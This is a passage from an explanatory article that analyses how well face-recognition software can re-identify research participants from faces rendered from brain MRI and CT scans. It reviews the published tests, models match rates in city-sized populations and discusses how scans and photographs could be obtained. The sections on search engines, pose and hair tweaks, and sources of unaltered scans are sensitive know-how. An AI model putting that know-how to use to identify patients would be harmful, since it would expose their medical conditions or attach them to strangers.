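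Parks and Monson found a highly significant difference between the two scanning protocols (p < 0.01). Possible reasons include slice thickness and partial coverage of the face. In *Reproducibility of Facial Information in Three-Dimensional Reconstructed Head Images*, match rates fell sharply with the thickest slices.

Even the highest rate is below the 78 percent that the Mayo team measured with low-dose CT scans and a gallery of 167 people. The Mayo team had several advantages, including five photographs of each person and software that was several years newer. Microsoft's service improved considerably between the first two Mayo tests, so a current program might do much better than Parks and Monson's did on the same 128 faces.

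These success rates are low but far above chance. Software that ranks the right photograph first for 6 percent of people in a gallery of 100,000 does so about 6,000 times as often as guessing would. If it also puts the right photograph among the first 50 for 30 percent of people, it correctly excludes 99.95 percent of the gallery for them, although the searcher can't tell which people those are.

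### Differences between ancestry groups

Match rates also differed between the three ancestry groups, again with p < 0.01. Biometric Update does not report which group the software matched most often or how large the differences were. By contrast, Parks and Monson found few significant differences between men and women or between three age groups.

At least three things could produce a difference between ancestry groups. The software may have been trained on photographs with more faces from some groups than others. The galleries may also have contained more photographs of some groups, and since most mistaken matches are to people of the same sex and ethnic group, someone from a heavily represented group has more potential lookalikes. Renderings also lack skin colour, which helps to tell some people apart in ordinary photographs, and its absence may make matching harder for some groups than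 for others.

If the gallery's composition caused the difference between the groups, their order could reverse with another country's photographs, but if the software caused it, the difference would persist wherever people used the program. Either way, one average rate for all 128 people would have been misleading for at least one of the three groups. Each group had only about 43 members if they were equal in size.

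Steeg and colleagues, who ran the web search, failed to find the only woman in their group from her bare MRI face. They mention evidence that face recognition is less accurate for women, but also cite a later study that traces the gap to hairstyles and facial hair in the test pictures. One woman's result can't show whether sex affects matching, and Parks and Monson's larger sample, which showed no clear sex difference, gives little support for a big one with hairless CT faces.

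### Four people and 800 million images

Steeg and colleagues, at the University Hospital Giessen, wanted to know whether someone without special training could identify a scanned person using only free tools. They chose FaceCheck.ID, a website that takes a picture of a face and returns a ranked list of similar faces from social media, blogs, videos and other web pages. Its index held over 800 million images in early 2024, with many people appearing in more than one.

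Three men and one woman from the research team took part, all aged 35 to 55 and of European descent. Each had an MRI scan with 1 mm voxels, based on a routine hospital examination, and a colleague turned it into a face and uploaded a screenshot. The researchers counted a search as successful if a correct photograph was among the first five results.

The researchers first uploaded an ordinary photograph of each participant to check that the engine could find that person. It found all four, and did so again after the researchers removed the hair from the photographs. This was an easy check, much like the one with identical copies in the Picasa test, because the study reports that the results for at least two participants included the uploaded photograph itself.

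The engine found two of the four MRI faces when they were seen from the front. The table shows the best position of any correct photograph.

| Picture uploaded | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph, with or without hair | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| MRI face from the front | Not found | 1st | Not found | 4th |
| MRI face, best of three other angles | Not found | 4th | Not found | 2nd |
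| MRI face, best of six stock hairstyles | Not found | 2nd | 26th | 1st |
| MRI face with the person's own hairstyle | 1st | 1st | 4th | 4th |

The 50 percent success rate is therefore a top-five rate. The rank-1 rate was one in four, because the correct photograph of participant 4 ranked fourth.

Four people are too few to estimate a rate reliably from either figure. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for two successes out of four runs from about 7 to 93 percent. If the true rate for people like these were 20 percent, a group of four would include two or more successes 18 percent of the time. The experiment shows that a web search with an MRI face can work, and Steeg and colleagues call their results "more qualitative". They contrast their 50 percent with a simulated rate of 0.6 percent, but the simulation was for scans from which software had removed the face.

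The rate also applies only to people who are easy to find online. The study included only social media users whose photographs appeared in a Google search for their names, and the researchers then confirmed that FaceCheck.ID had indexed them. This was in effect a closed-set test with a very large gallery. If the engine had photographs of only one in three of a study's participants, it would find one in six of all participants at the same level of performance.

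The researchers had good reasons for choosing such a small, selective sample. European and German data-protection rules led them to admit only team members who fully understood what they were agreeing to, and testing whether the engine can recognise a rendering requires people whose photographs it has indexed. As a result, however, the 50 percent figure leaves out one of an ordinary patient's main protections, which is that the engine may never have indexed a usable photograph of them.

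Steeg and colleagues also suggest that people with more photographs online are easier to identify. Participant 2, whose photograph search returned four correct results, was the easiest to find. But the engine also found participant 4, whose photograph search returned only one, and missed participants 1 and 3, whose searches returned two each. Some of these results may be the same photograph on different websites, so the counts don't reliably measure how many pictures each person had. The idea is plausible because each extra picture is another chance of a similar pose, but four participants are too few to establish it.

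### What hair and head position changed

One scan can produce many pictures, so Steeg and colleagues tried several variations. Turning the head to match the pose in participant 4's web photograph moved the correct result from fourth place to second. The same change moved participant 2's best result from first place to 17th, and another angle found neither participant. A searcher who doesn't know which photograph to look for can't know in advance which angle to use.

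That sensitivity is normal for this kind of software. A slide presentation by Patrick Grother, a face-recognition specialist at NIST, describes a "capture envelope" of conditions in which face recognition should work. Within it, the head can turn about 5 degrees to the side, pitch 5 degrees up or down, and tilt 8 degrees. The presentation also lists closed eyes, which all the MRI faces had, as a problem.

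Hair made the most striking difference. When the researchers gave each MRI face the hairstyle from that person's own photograph, the engine found all four people within the first five results. Black-and-white versions gave the same results, so colour was not the reason.

Someone who has only a scan could not do this, because they would not know the person's hairstyle. It is also unclear whether the engine was matching the face or the hair. The hair came from the photograph used as the check, and the engine's index apparently contained that same photograph for some participants, so the uploaded picture may have included part of the image the engine was supposed to find. The study does not report a test of this, such as putting participant 1's hair on participant 3's face. If the engine had still returned participant 1, the hair would have accounted for much of the match.

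Guessing a hairstyle worked much less well. Steeg and colleagues tried six stock hairstyles on each of the four faces, making 24 searches. A correct photograph appeared in the results of 11 searches, but among the first five results in only two. For participant 4, one hairstyle moved the correct photograph up from fourth to first, while the other five moved it down, in one case to 31st. On average, faces without added hair did better than faces with the wrong hair, and Steeg and colleagues conclude that adding hair at random is more likely to produce a wrong identification than a right one.

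Trying more pictures also means looking through more results. The researchers ran ten searches with MRI faces for each participant, not counting searches that used the participant's own hair. The 20 searches for participants 1 and 3 returned 1,422 results, some of them probably repeats. One result was correct, and it ranked 26th.

### Why someone still has to pick the right face

The four searches with frontal MRI faces returned 284 results, of which five showed the right person. The researchers could spot those five because they knew whom they were looking for. Someone with anonymous scans would see four lists of about 70 faces each and couldn't tell from a list's length whether it included the right person. The lists had 68 and 71 entries for participants 1 and 3, whom the engine missed, and 74 and 71 for the two people it found.

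When the engine searched with the four participants' photographs, only nine of its 246 results were correct, but the first result was correct every time. With the faces reconstructed from MRI scans, the first result was the wrong person for three of the four scans.

Some of the wrong results were famous people. The engine frequently returned Lady Gaga for participant 1, the British politician Richard Tice for participant 3 and the former tennis player Boris Becker for participant 4. For participant 2, the celebrity changed with the haircut. Famous people have thousands of pictures online, taken from many angles, which probably makes a chance resemblance to any given face more likely. Most searchers would doubt that Lady Gaga had joined a small German brain study, but they would not have that reason to reject an unknown woman of the right age who looked just as similar.

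Police searches have the same limitation. King (2024), in *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King*, explains that police compare a suspect's picture with repositories that often hold millions of images, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs. The software returns a list of people with similar facial features. King stresses that such a search does not produce a positive identification and should not be expected to. NEC's brochure for its police product Reveal likewise describes tools that let a forensic examiner compare the original picture with the candidates after the search.

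The scores don't help much either, because they tend to rise with the size of the gallery, as NIST observes. A score that would be convincing among 84 volunteers may be ordinary for the best-scoring stranger among 800 million images. A searcher therefore can't use a threshold from a small laboratory test to decide which web results to believe.

Chen and colleagues' CT study gives a rough idea of how well a person could pick the right face from a search's results. Its viewers, who chose from five photographs or "none of the above", apparently found the right photograph about 72 percent of the time when it was there, and picked a stranger half the time when it was not. If viewers did equally well with Parks and Monson's lists of 50, then at the lowest top-50 rate, 31 percent, they would name about 22 of every 100 scanned people correctly and attach a stranger's name to at least 35. At the highest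 rate, 91 percent, they would name about 66 correctly and at least five wrongly.

Real viewers would probably do worse than this, because Chen's line-ups were fairly easy. A candidate list has ten times as many faces, and they are the ones the software found most similar in the whole gallery.

Training helps with ordinary photographs. NIST's *Study Reveals Forensic Facial Examiners Can Be Near Perfect* describes tests in which examiners from the FBI and other agencies compared faces in pairs of pictures. But trained examiners can still make mistakes when the pictures are poor. The Intercept's *How a Facial Recognition Mismatch Can Ruin Your Life* (2016) describes the case of Steve Talley, a Denver man suspected of bank robbery. An FBI examiner compared pictures of Talley with grainy surveillance images and wrongly concluded that the robber in one set "appears to be Talley".

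The examiner in Talley's case had found similarities in the shape of the head, the chin, the jaw line, mole marks and the ears. A face rendered from a scan has no mole marks and may be dented around the ears, so an examiner would lose some of the details most useful for telling similar people apart. The examiner would still face the kind of resemblance in the jaw and chin that was misleading in Talley's case.

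Lookalikes are not hard to find, even without specialised software. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* used Google's image search to find presumably innocent people who resembled three criminal suspects in surveillance pictures. The searches produced between five and nine candidates for each suspect. Ninety-one students then rated the resemblance on a scale from 1 to 7, and the three best candidates for one suspect scored between 2.95 and 3.73 on average. These scores are modest, but the students could compare hair, skin and expression. A grey rendering from a scan shows fewer details that could rule out a lookalike.

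As that study's title indicates, expectations can also affect how people judge the faces on a list. Someone trying to identify a scan may know the patient's age, sex and hospital. These details help rule out candidates, but they don't make a remaining candidate's face any more similar to the scan. A 60-year-old man who lives near the hospital may seem like an obvious match even though he is only one of several thousand local men of that age.

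Still, a list of possible matches can be valuable to someone willing to investigate it. Steeg and colleagues mention journalists who in November 2023 used PimEyes, another face search engine, and photographs about 30 years old to track down a former member of the Red Army Faction, a German terrorist group. Police arrested the ex-terrorist three months later without using the journalists' result. The journalists had real photographs and were looking for a known person, so they could check whether a candidate's life matched what was known about that person. Someone trying to identify the person in an unnamed scan would have far fewer clues.

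A mistake at this stage harms somebody who was never in the study. Steeg and colleagues point out that a wrong identification can be as damaging as a correct one. They describe a man arrested at an airport in 2019 for a theft three years earlier. Investigators later blamed the way people had interpreted the software's suggestions, rather than the suggestions themselves. With a medical scan, the equivalent error would attach a stranger's tumour or dementia to a healthy person's name.

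### Tests since 2024

No one appears to have run a larger open-web test of faces reconstructed from MRI or CT scans since Steeg's. Later studies have used small photograph galleries or compared scans with other scans.

The expert consensus that Pernet and colleagues published in November 2026 gave unaltered structural MRI and CT scans a re-identification rating of 4 out of 5, assuming high resolution and coverage of the whole head. For the claim that ordinary face-recognition software can match such scans to photographs, it still cites the same evidence, the 2019 Mayo experiment with 84 volunteers and Steeg's experiment with four.

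A larger test could use the millions of photographs that search engines already have. It would need perhaps 100 volunteers whom the researchers had not selected for being easy to find, as well as some people with no photographs in the index, to measure false matches. With 100 volunteers, a success rate of 50 percent would have a confidence interval of about 40 to 60 percent, instead of 7 to 93 percent.

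## Estimating success in a whole population

No one has yet tested matching on a whole city, so the success rate at that scale has to be calculated. The Transmitter's *Why concern about facial recognition from brain scans is overblown* pointed out early in the debate that matching a face within a panel of a few dozen well-matched pictures is a much more constrained problem than identifying someone among the general public. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it is hard to work out how far the success rate falls. Calculations for the same 865,000 people range from 0.03 percent to more than 50 percent, depending mainly on whether the scans still include the face.

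### Why the rate falls as the gallery grows

The right face's score doesn't depend on how many other faces are in the gallery, but to rank first it must score higher than all of them. If each stranger has a probability *q* of outscoring it, independently of the others, the right face ranks first in a gallery of *N* people with probability (1 − *q*)^(*N*−1).

| Strangers who outscore the right face | First among 84 | First among 6,500 | First among 865,000 |
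| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 42% |

Software would nearly always find either person in the table among 84 volunteers, but in a city it would find one almost half the time and the other never. A test with 84 or 182 people can't show how many volunteers are like each of them, so any estimate for a city depends on an assumption about that number.

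### A simulation of Pittsburgh

The best-known estimate comes from *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, a 2024 study by Anita Jwa, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Russell Poldrack of Stanford University. They knew of no collection of paired photographs and MRI scans large enough for a realistic test, so they simulated one with random numbers.

The researchers represented each simulated person's facial features with 1,000 numbers drawn from a bell curve. They added random noise to those numbers to imitate a second picture of the same person. A program then compared the noisy version with everyone's original numbers and chose the closest by straight-line (Euclidean) distance, a method called nearest-neighbour matching.

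The amount of noise determines how hard matching is. Jwa and colleagues adjusted it until the program matched about 38 or 10 percent of a population of 157. The Mayo team had measured these rates for scans de-faced with pydeface, the higher one with an average face filling the gap and the lower one without. With 1,000 features to compare, the noise has to be about 14 times as large as the differences between people to bring the rate down to 38 percent, because even weak resemblances add up across that many features.

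The researchers then kept the noise fixed and enlarged the population. They imagined a study that had recruited adults aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh metropolitan area, which has 2.35 million residents, about 865,000 of them in that age range. Knowing that the participant is a woman cuts the pool to 423,000, and knowing that she is 25 to 29 cuts it to 70,000. Also knowing that she is Black leaves about 6,500 people.

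| Pool | People | Match rate, gap filled with an average face | Match rate, de-faced scan as shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory test | 157 | 37.6% | 9.6% |
| Black women aged 25–29 | 6,500 | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| Women aged 25–29 | 70,000 | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Women aged 20–49 | 423,000 | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Adults aged 20–49 | 865,000 | 0.6% | 0.03% |

In the 38 percent version, the match rate falls to between 29 and 40 percent of its previous value with each tenfold increase in the population. The rates remain far above chance, since a random guess among 865,000 people would be right about 0.0001 percent of the time.

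Jwa and colleagues call the likelihood for ordinary de-faced scans substantially low. They describe the 8.6 percent as worrisome, although reaching it would take a skilled and motivated person. They also note that shared brain data usually give a participant's exact age, whereas their census figures use five-year age groups. With an exact age, the pool of 6,500 women would shrink to about 1,300, and the match rate would be roughly 17 percent.

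### Where the simulation doesn't apply

All of these figures are for scans from which software had removed the face. The 0.6 percent figure therefore does not directly apply to unaltered scans, which start from a match rate of 97 or 98 percent instead of 38 percent. Steeg and colleagues compared the 0.6 percent with their own 50 percent for unaltered scans, but the two figures would differ greatly even if the simulation were perfectly accurate.

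The simulation also doesn't fit the attacker Jwa and colleagues describe. That attacker starts with a person from the population and wants to know whether that person took part in the study and, if so, which scan is theirs. This is a photo-to-scan search, so the gallery consists of the study's scans and stays the same size however many people live in Pittsburgh. The simulation instead enlarges the population, as in a scan-to-photo search.

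Jwa and colleagues call the problem "sample-to-population", but they acknowledge that someone who already suspects a particular person would search only the dataset. Their example is the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which had about 5,000 participants at roughly 50 centres. A searcher who knew which centre the person had attended would have only about 100 scans to compare, fewer than in the laboratory test.

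Another problem is that the simulated people are unrelated sets of random numbers, so a young Black woman resembles an old white man as much as she resembles another young Black woman. Real software confuses people from the same group far more often than people from different groups. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reports false-match rates for one algorithm comparing pictures of men aged 20 to 35. With the threshold fixed, the rate was often only about 1 in a million for two men born in different parts of the world, but it ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 for men born in the same region.

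Knowing someone's age, sex and race therefore helps a searcher less than the simulation suggests. It removes hundreds of thousands of faces, but the software would seldom have confused most of them with the right one. The laboratory test that set the noise level used a mixed group of men and women of many ages, so only a few of the 157 faces were very similar to any one participant's. Every face in the pool of 6,500 is that similar, so the 8.6 percent estimate is probably too high. The 0.6 percent estimate is less affected, because the laboratory group and the city are both mixed.

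### The same calculation for unaltered scans

A short formula can extend the calculation to scans that still have faces. Suppose that wrong faces' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that right faces' scores follow a curve of the same width with a higher average, *d*. The rank-1 match rate in a gallery of *N* people is then

*P* = ∫ φ(*x* − *d*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

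Here φ(*x* − *d*) is the relative likelihood that the right face scores *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that one wrong face scores less than *x*. Raising Φ(*x*) to the power *N* − 1 gives the chance that all the wrong faces score less than *x*. The integral averages this chance over every score the right face could get. This is the same calculation as in the first table, but for a spread of people instead of two invented ones.

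The formula closely reproduces the Stanford simulation. With *d* set to 2.32, it gives 37.6 percent for 157 people, 8.6 percent for 6,500 and 0.7 percent for 865,000, where the simulation gave 0.6 percent. The results match because distances built from 1,000 noisy features almost exactly follow two bell curves of equal width.

For unaltered scans, *d* has to match the Mayo results instead. It must be 3.49 to match the 2019 result (70 correct out of 84) and 4.91 to match the 2022 result (178 out of 182). The table applies both values to the Pittsburgh pools. Its figures illustrate what the assumptions imply and are not measurements.

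| People in the gallery | Starting from 83% of 84 | Starting from 98% of 182 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,500 | 41% | 87% |
| 70,000 | 22% | 72% |
| 423,000 | 12% | 58% |
| 865,000 | 10% | 53% |

The two laboratory results are 15 percentage points apart, but the estimates for the whole pool differ by 43 points. Programs with match rates close to 100 percent can still differ a lot in how well they separate faces, and the difference shows only in a large gallery. On the same assumptions, free software that matched 59 percent of the 182 volunteers would match about 3 percent of people in the pool of 865,000.

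The small number of volunteers adds further uncertainty to estimates for a whole city. The confidence interval for the 2019 result is 74 to 90 percent, which corresponds to a success rate of 5 to 16 percent among 865,000 people. The 2022 result, based on four failures among 182 volunteers, has an interval of 94 to 99 percent, which corresponds to roughly 35 to 68 percent in the same population.

The assumed shape of the curves matters even more. Right faces' scores may vary more or less than wrong faces' scores. The next table keeps the laboratory results fixed and changes only the width of the right faces' curve.

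| Spread of right faces' scores, compared with wrong faces' scores | Among 865,000, starting from 83% of 84 | Among 865,000, starting from 98% of 182 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half as wide | under 0.1% | 8% |
| Equal | 10% | 53% |
| Twice as wide | 42% | 84% |

All three assumptions fit the Mayo results equally well, but the forecasts based on the 98 percent figure range from 8 to 84 percent. If the correct faces' scores are widely spread, the few laboratory failures come from people with exceptionally low scores, and most other people's correct faces score high enough to outrank every other face in a city. If the scores are close together, almost everyone passes the laboratory test by a similar, modest margin, so most of them fail in a larger gallery.

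The Mayo team could narrow this range without recruiting more volunteers. Its software scored every volunteer against every scan, and the distribution of those scores would show which row of the table is most accurate. The extreme scores would remain uncertain, because 182 people yield only about 33,000 wrong pairings, while a search of the city depends on resemblances rarer than one in 100,000.

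The few real searches of large galleries don't show whether these predictions are accurate either. The formula predicts that software able to match 78 percent of CT faces among 167 people would match about 20 percent among 100,000. Parks and Monson's rates for CT faces ranged from 6 to 61 percent, which is too wide a range to test that prediction. For 800 million faces, the equal-width curves and the 98 percent starting point predict a rate of about 13 percent. Steeg and colleagues' search engine ranked the right person first for one of four MRI faces. If the true rate were 13 percent, there would be a 43 percent chance of at least one such match in four searches.

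### How searches with photographs scale

In 2018 tests of matching photographs to other photographs, which NIST reported in 2019, the most accurate algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.26 percent of mugshot searches among 640,000 people and 0.31 percent among 12 million. For some of the better algorithms, the miss rate grew roughly in proportion to *N* to the power of 0.06, where *N* is the number of people in the gallery, so a gallery ten times as large produced only about 15 percent more misses.

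Equal-width bell curves predict a larger increase than this. Curves fitted to the miss rate of 0.26 percent at 640,000 would give more than 1 percent at 12 million. The mugshot results look much more like the widely spread scores in the bottom row of the last table.

NIST's analysis of the failures helps to explain this. When it left out searches with profile views, pictures without a real face and mislabelled photographs, the miss rate fell from 0.31 to 0.13 percent. More than half of the misses therefore came from pictures that would probably have failed in a gallery of any size. Other misses were due to ageing, injuries or a second face in the picture, such as one printed on a T-shirt. For most of the remaining people, the correct photograph scored so far above the others that adding millions of faces made no difference.

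If scans behave like mugshots, this suggests that a searcher would succeed more than 53 percent of the time. Perhaps the four people whom the software missed in 2022 had unusually poor scans, and the other 178 would have been easy to find in a city. But everybody's rendering has the same flaws, such as missing hair and closed eyes, which could lower the scores of all the correct matches and leave many people only just ahead of their closest lookalike. Mugshot results can't show which possibility is more likely for scans.

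The baseline miss rates also differ widely. Microsoft's software missed 2.2 percent of the Mayo volunteers in a gallery of 182, using five new photographs of each. The best mugshot algorithm missed about 0.3 percent in a gallery of about 12 million.

Even with ordinary photographs, the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of picture. The table shows results from the 2018 tests for Microsoft-5, an algorithm from the company whose service the Mayo team used. NIST's "wild" pictures come from photojournalists and amateur photographers, and of the three kinds they are the most like what a searcher would find on the web.

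| Pictures | Right person not ranked first | Right person missed when 1% of searches for absent people may return a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mugshots | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Webcam pictures | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Wild pictures | 3.3% | 34.4% |

A score threshold causes far more missed matches with poor pictures than with good ones. The software ranks the right person first in about 97 percent of searches with wild pictures, but in many of those searches that person's score is no higher than a stranger could get. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, found a similar weakness with photographs from kiosks built like cash machines, where people may look down and the picture may cut off part of the face. Even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above 20 percent on these photographs.

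Mugshot search results have had little room to improve since 2018. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in 2023 that the vendor Idemia had reached 99.88 percent accuracy with the gallery of 12 million. Its miss rate of 0.12 percent was almost the same as the 0.13 percent of the best 2018 algorithm after NIST left out the unsuitable pictures. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top performance in the latest round of NIST's one-to-many tests.

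Algorithms are now improving mainly on difficult pictures. In June 2026 Grother described using ten algorithms to search for a 2004 portrait of himself among pictures of 12 million other people. Searches with photographs taken as late as 2021 returned the portrait in first place with a high score, as did searches with one photograph in full profile and another with the head pitched by 55 degrees. A few pictures were still too difficult for most of the algorithms.

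Such results make it plausible that current software would also do better with renderings than the software of 2022 did. Grother writes that a face search succeeds "100% of the time" provided that the software is a recent leading product, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, and the search picture is unmanipulated and free of serious quality problems. A face rendered from a scan doesn't meet the quality requirement because its eyes are closed.

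Pictures outside the normal range can also raise strangers' scores. Grother shows that very low-resolution pictures of two different people can produce a high similarity score, and that false matches become more common as heads turn away from the camera. If renderings have the same effect, scores for the wrong faces would rise while scores for the right faces fell. The Mayo match rates already include any such effect in a small gallery, but a threshold set with ordinary photographs would then produce more false matches than expected.

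### When the person may not be in the study

Jwa and colleagues describe an attacker who starts with a city resident and wants to know whether that person took part in the study. This attacker faces a different difficulty. The gallery is small, but almost none of the city's residents are in it.

Suppose a study has scanned 1,000 of the 865,000 people, and the software finds the right scan for 80 percent of participants but also returns a match for 1 percent of nonparticipants. A searcher who tried every resident's photograph would get 800 correct matches from participants and 8,640 false ones from the other 864,000 people. About 8 percent of the 9,440 matches would be correct.

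The same holds for a single search with a randomly chosen resident's photograph. A match raises the chance that the person took part from 0.12 percent to about 8 percent, so about 11 out of 12 such matches would still be wrong. For a match to be more likely right than wrong, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 1 in 1,080.

The chance that a match is right depends heavily on what the searcher already knows. If *p* is the chance, before the search, that the person took part, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the chance that a match is right is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

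| Chance beforehand that the person took part | Chance that a match is right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 865 (random resident) | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

A match is therefore far more likely to be correct for a neighbour who has heard a credible rumour that someone took part than for a company that compares a whole city's photographs with a dataset, even if both use the same software and scans. The formula slightly overstates the chance of a correct match in both cases, because it assumes that the software never returns the wrong scan for somebody who did take part.

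The rates of 80 and 1 percent are invented, and no published test on unaltered scans and photographs has measured both rates. They may be too optimistic. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the algorithms whose results on wild pictures NIST listed in 2018 found only 62 to 69 percent of the people they should have found, even though both pictures were photographs. Stricter thresholds miss more people. When Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka allowed only one false positive in 1,000 searches among 12 million mugshots, the two best algorithms missed 3 to 5 percent of people, and the others missed more than 8 percent. Searching a study with 1,000 scans would involve far fewer comparisons, which would help, but the pictures would be much worse than mugshots.

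A single false-positive rate for a city also hides large differences between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example of an algorithm whose rate was about 200 times as high for women born in East Asia as for women born in Eastern Europe. The gallery contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, but the extra chances of a false match explain only a small part of the difference. In a mixed city, a match might therefore be much less trustworthy for some groups of residents than for others.

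NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a searcher can't tell from the score alone how much to trust a match. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* trains a classifier to predict whether the top-ranked person is the one in the search picture. The classifier worked with four face-recognition programs, including on pictures degraded by blur, low resolution or sunglasses. It uses other gallery pictures of the top-ranked person. A scan can supply dozens of renderings, but they all share the same facial shape and distortions, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between separate photographs.

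None of this protects people who the searcher knows took part. A relative who drove someone to the scanning appointment can accept the best match without applying a threshold, so the closed-set rate applies. At one centre of the Alzheimer's study, with about 100 unaltered scans of the kind the Mayo team used, that rate would be close to the laboratory results of 83 to 98 percent. If the relative had to search all 5,000 participants, the equal-width curves would give about 43 percent from the 2019 starting point and 88 percent from the 2022 one. For de-faced scans at a single centre, filling the gap with an average face would give about 43 percent, about 70 times the 0.6 percent that the simulation produced for the city.

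## What an attempt outside the laboratory would need

A relative who wants to search 100 scans from one research centre must first obtain them with the faces intact. In the laboratory tests, the researchers already had the scans, took the photographs themselves and could use good software. Anyone else would have to obtain the scans, photographs and software, and would need a motive for doing so.

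### Getting the scans

The most accessible scans are mostly the hardest to match to photographs. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* reports that open data-sharing sites commonly require contributors to de-face scans first, and that OpenNeuro, a site where anyone can download brain scans, also makes them destroy any key linking participants' code numbers to their names. Studies that share scans with faces often restrict access to researchers whose credentials they have checked and who sign a data use agreement, a contract governing how they use the data.

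Scans with intact faces are probably most common in US studies of ageing. Clunie and colleagues report that these studies typically left the face in because researchers thought face recognition would fail or nobody would try it, and feared that removing the face would disturb their measurements. The records accompanying these scans are also more likely than most to mention dementia.

Almost every agreement forbids users to identify or contact participants, as the Mayo Clinic pointed out when it announced its 2019 result. Kevin Pelphrey, a neurology professor at the University of Virginia, stressed this in a 2020 viewpoint now on The Transmitter's website, warning that offenders risk discipline at work, financial liability and perhaps prosecution. He also said they would break HIPAA's privacy rule, but that rule governs health information held by organisations such as hospitals and insurers,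 so it may not apply to a private person who downloads a research file.

These penalties should deter a researcher with a career to lose. They do less to stop someone who signs up under a false name, which some repositories would not detect. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human-data access policy* (2026) reports that most open repositories require no prior approval and grant access as soon as the requester accepts the terms. Research groups also still share a good deal of data privately, under whatever agreement they negotiate.

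Someone could also get scans without going through the repositories. Pelphrey quotes the Mayo team's supplement to the 2019 study, which mentions hospital scans being passed on to data brokers and analytics companies, and people gaining access to the computers or cloud storage where scans are kept. He thought the risk was minimal overall but called these possibilities "truly Orwellian". Scans can also leak by accident. *A survey of U.S. public perspectives on facial recognition technology* (Katsanis, Claes and colleagues, 2021) mentions that patients' medical images have turned up in Google image searches.

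### Photographs of older volunteers

A relative or neighbour can photograph a volunteer, but a stranger has to use whatever is online. For many volunteers in ageing studies that may be very little, perhaps a group picture on a club's website or a portrait from before they retired.

Old pictures were useful in the PimEyes search for the former Red Army Faction member, but that search compared photographs with photographs. Nobody seems to have measured how well software matches a head scan to a picture taken decades earlier. The closest test is the web search by Steeg and colleagues, whose four participants were middle-aged and easy to find online. The match rate for 80-year-olds would very likely be lower, because fewer of them have usable pictures online and those pictures would often be older.

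The supply of pictures is growing. Steeg and colleagues point to traffic cameras, police body cameras and dashboard cameras in the United States, which record people without asking them. Most of this footage would help only someone who can search it, such as a police force, and not a curious neighbour or a data thief.

### Software and the rules on face search

Microsoft has restricted access to its face service to prevent misuse. One group at the 2023 National Cancer Institute workshop considered the service for testing de-facing programs, found the access requirements too strict, and used free software instead. The restrictions make it harder to use the best-tested method for reaching a 98 percent match rate. But Prakaashana and colleagues matched up to 59 percent of their volunteers with free packages, which no company can withdraw from people who already have them.

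Web search engines for faces are even easier to use. Steeg and colleagues found both PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID among Google's first ten results for "face recognition search engine" in March 2024. FaceCheck.ID allowed unlimited free searches at the time, and each attempt took at most ten minutes, from loading the scan to reading the results.

Steeg and colleagues observe that many face search engines are available in the EU. European law ought to make such searches difficult, because Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive and normally requires that person's consent to process it.

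Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the web or security cameras. Steeg and colleagues expected the Act to restrict public use of biometric identification, as a high-risk application, from 2026. However, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even when those duties apply, a search engine run from a country without such rules may remain accessible from Europe, and the EU would have to find a way to enforce its rules there.

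### Motives and recorded cases

Most brain scans would not be worth the effort. Jwa and colleagues argue that data from a typical psychology experiment contain little that an intruder could not learn more easily from someone's social media, search history or phone location. They make an exception for clinical studies, whose records may show a rare disease or an early sign of dementia. The son or daughter in Schwarz's list of motives would be looking for that kind of record and could not get the same information from social media.

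There appears to be no published report of anyone identifying a research participant from the face in a scan, apart from experiments with consenting volunteers. Jwa and colleagues knew of none in 2024. In March 2026 the psychologist Mariam Aly told The Transmitter that proposed US restrictions on sharing looked like "a reaction to a problem that doesn't exist".

The lack of reports is weak evidence that no search has succeeded, because a successful one would rarely come to light. The matching takes place on the searcher's own computer or through a search engine, where the repository's staff can't see it. The searcher has usually broken an agreement and has good reason to keep quiet. The person identified may never find out, since an employer or insurer who acted on a diagnosis would be unlikely to say where it came from.

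Nobody watches closely for misuse, either. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, start proactively monitoring whether researchers follow the security rules for human genetic data. If oversight needed strengthening even for genetic data, a forbidden face search could easily go unnoticed.

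A lack of public reports can be weak evidence that no identifications have taken place. Suppose one in 100 identifications became public. Even after 50 identifications, there would be a 60 percent chance that none had been reported. If half became public, ten identifications would almost certainly have produced at least one report.

How much we can infer from the lack of reported cases therefore depends on who is searching. A reporter who put a name to a hospital's "anonymous" scan would publish the story, and any interested reporter could have learned from the 2019 Mayo letter that this might be possible. No such story has appeared in seven years, which suggests that few reporters have tried or that those who tried failed. We can infer almost nothing about relatives, colleagues or insurers from the lack of reports.

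### The dispute over the size of the risk

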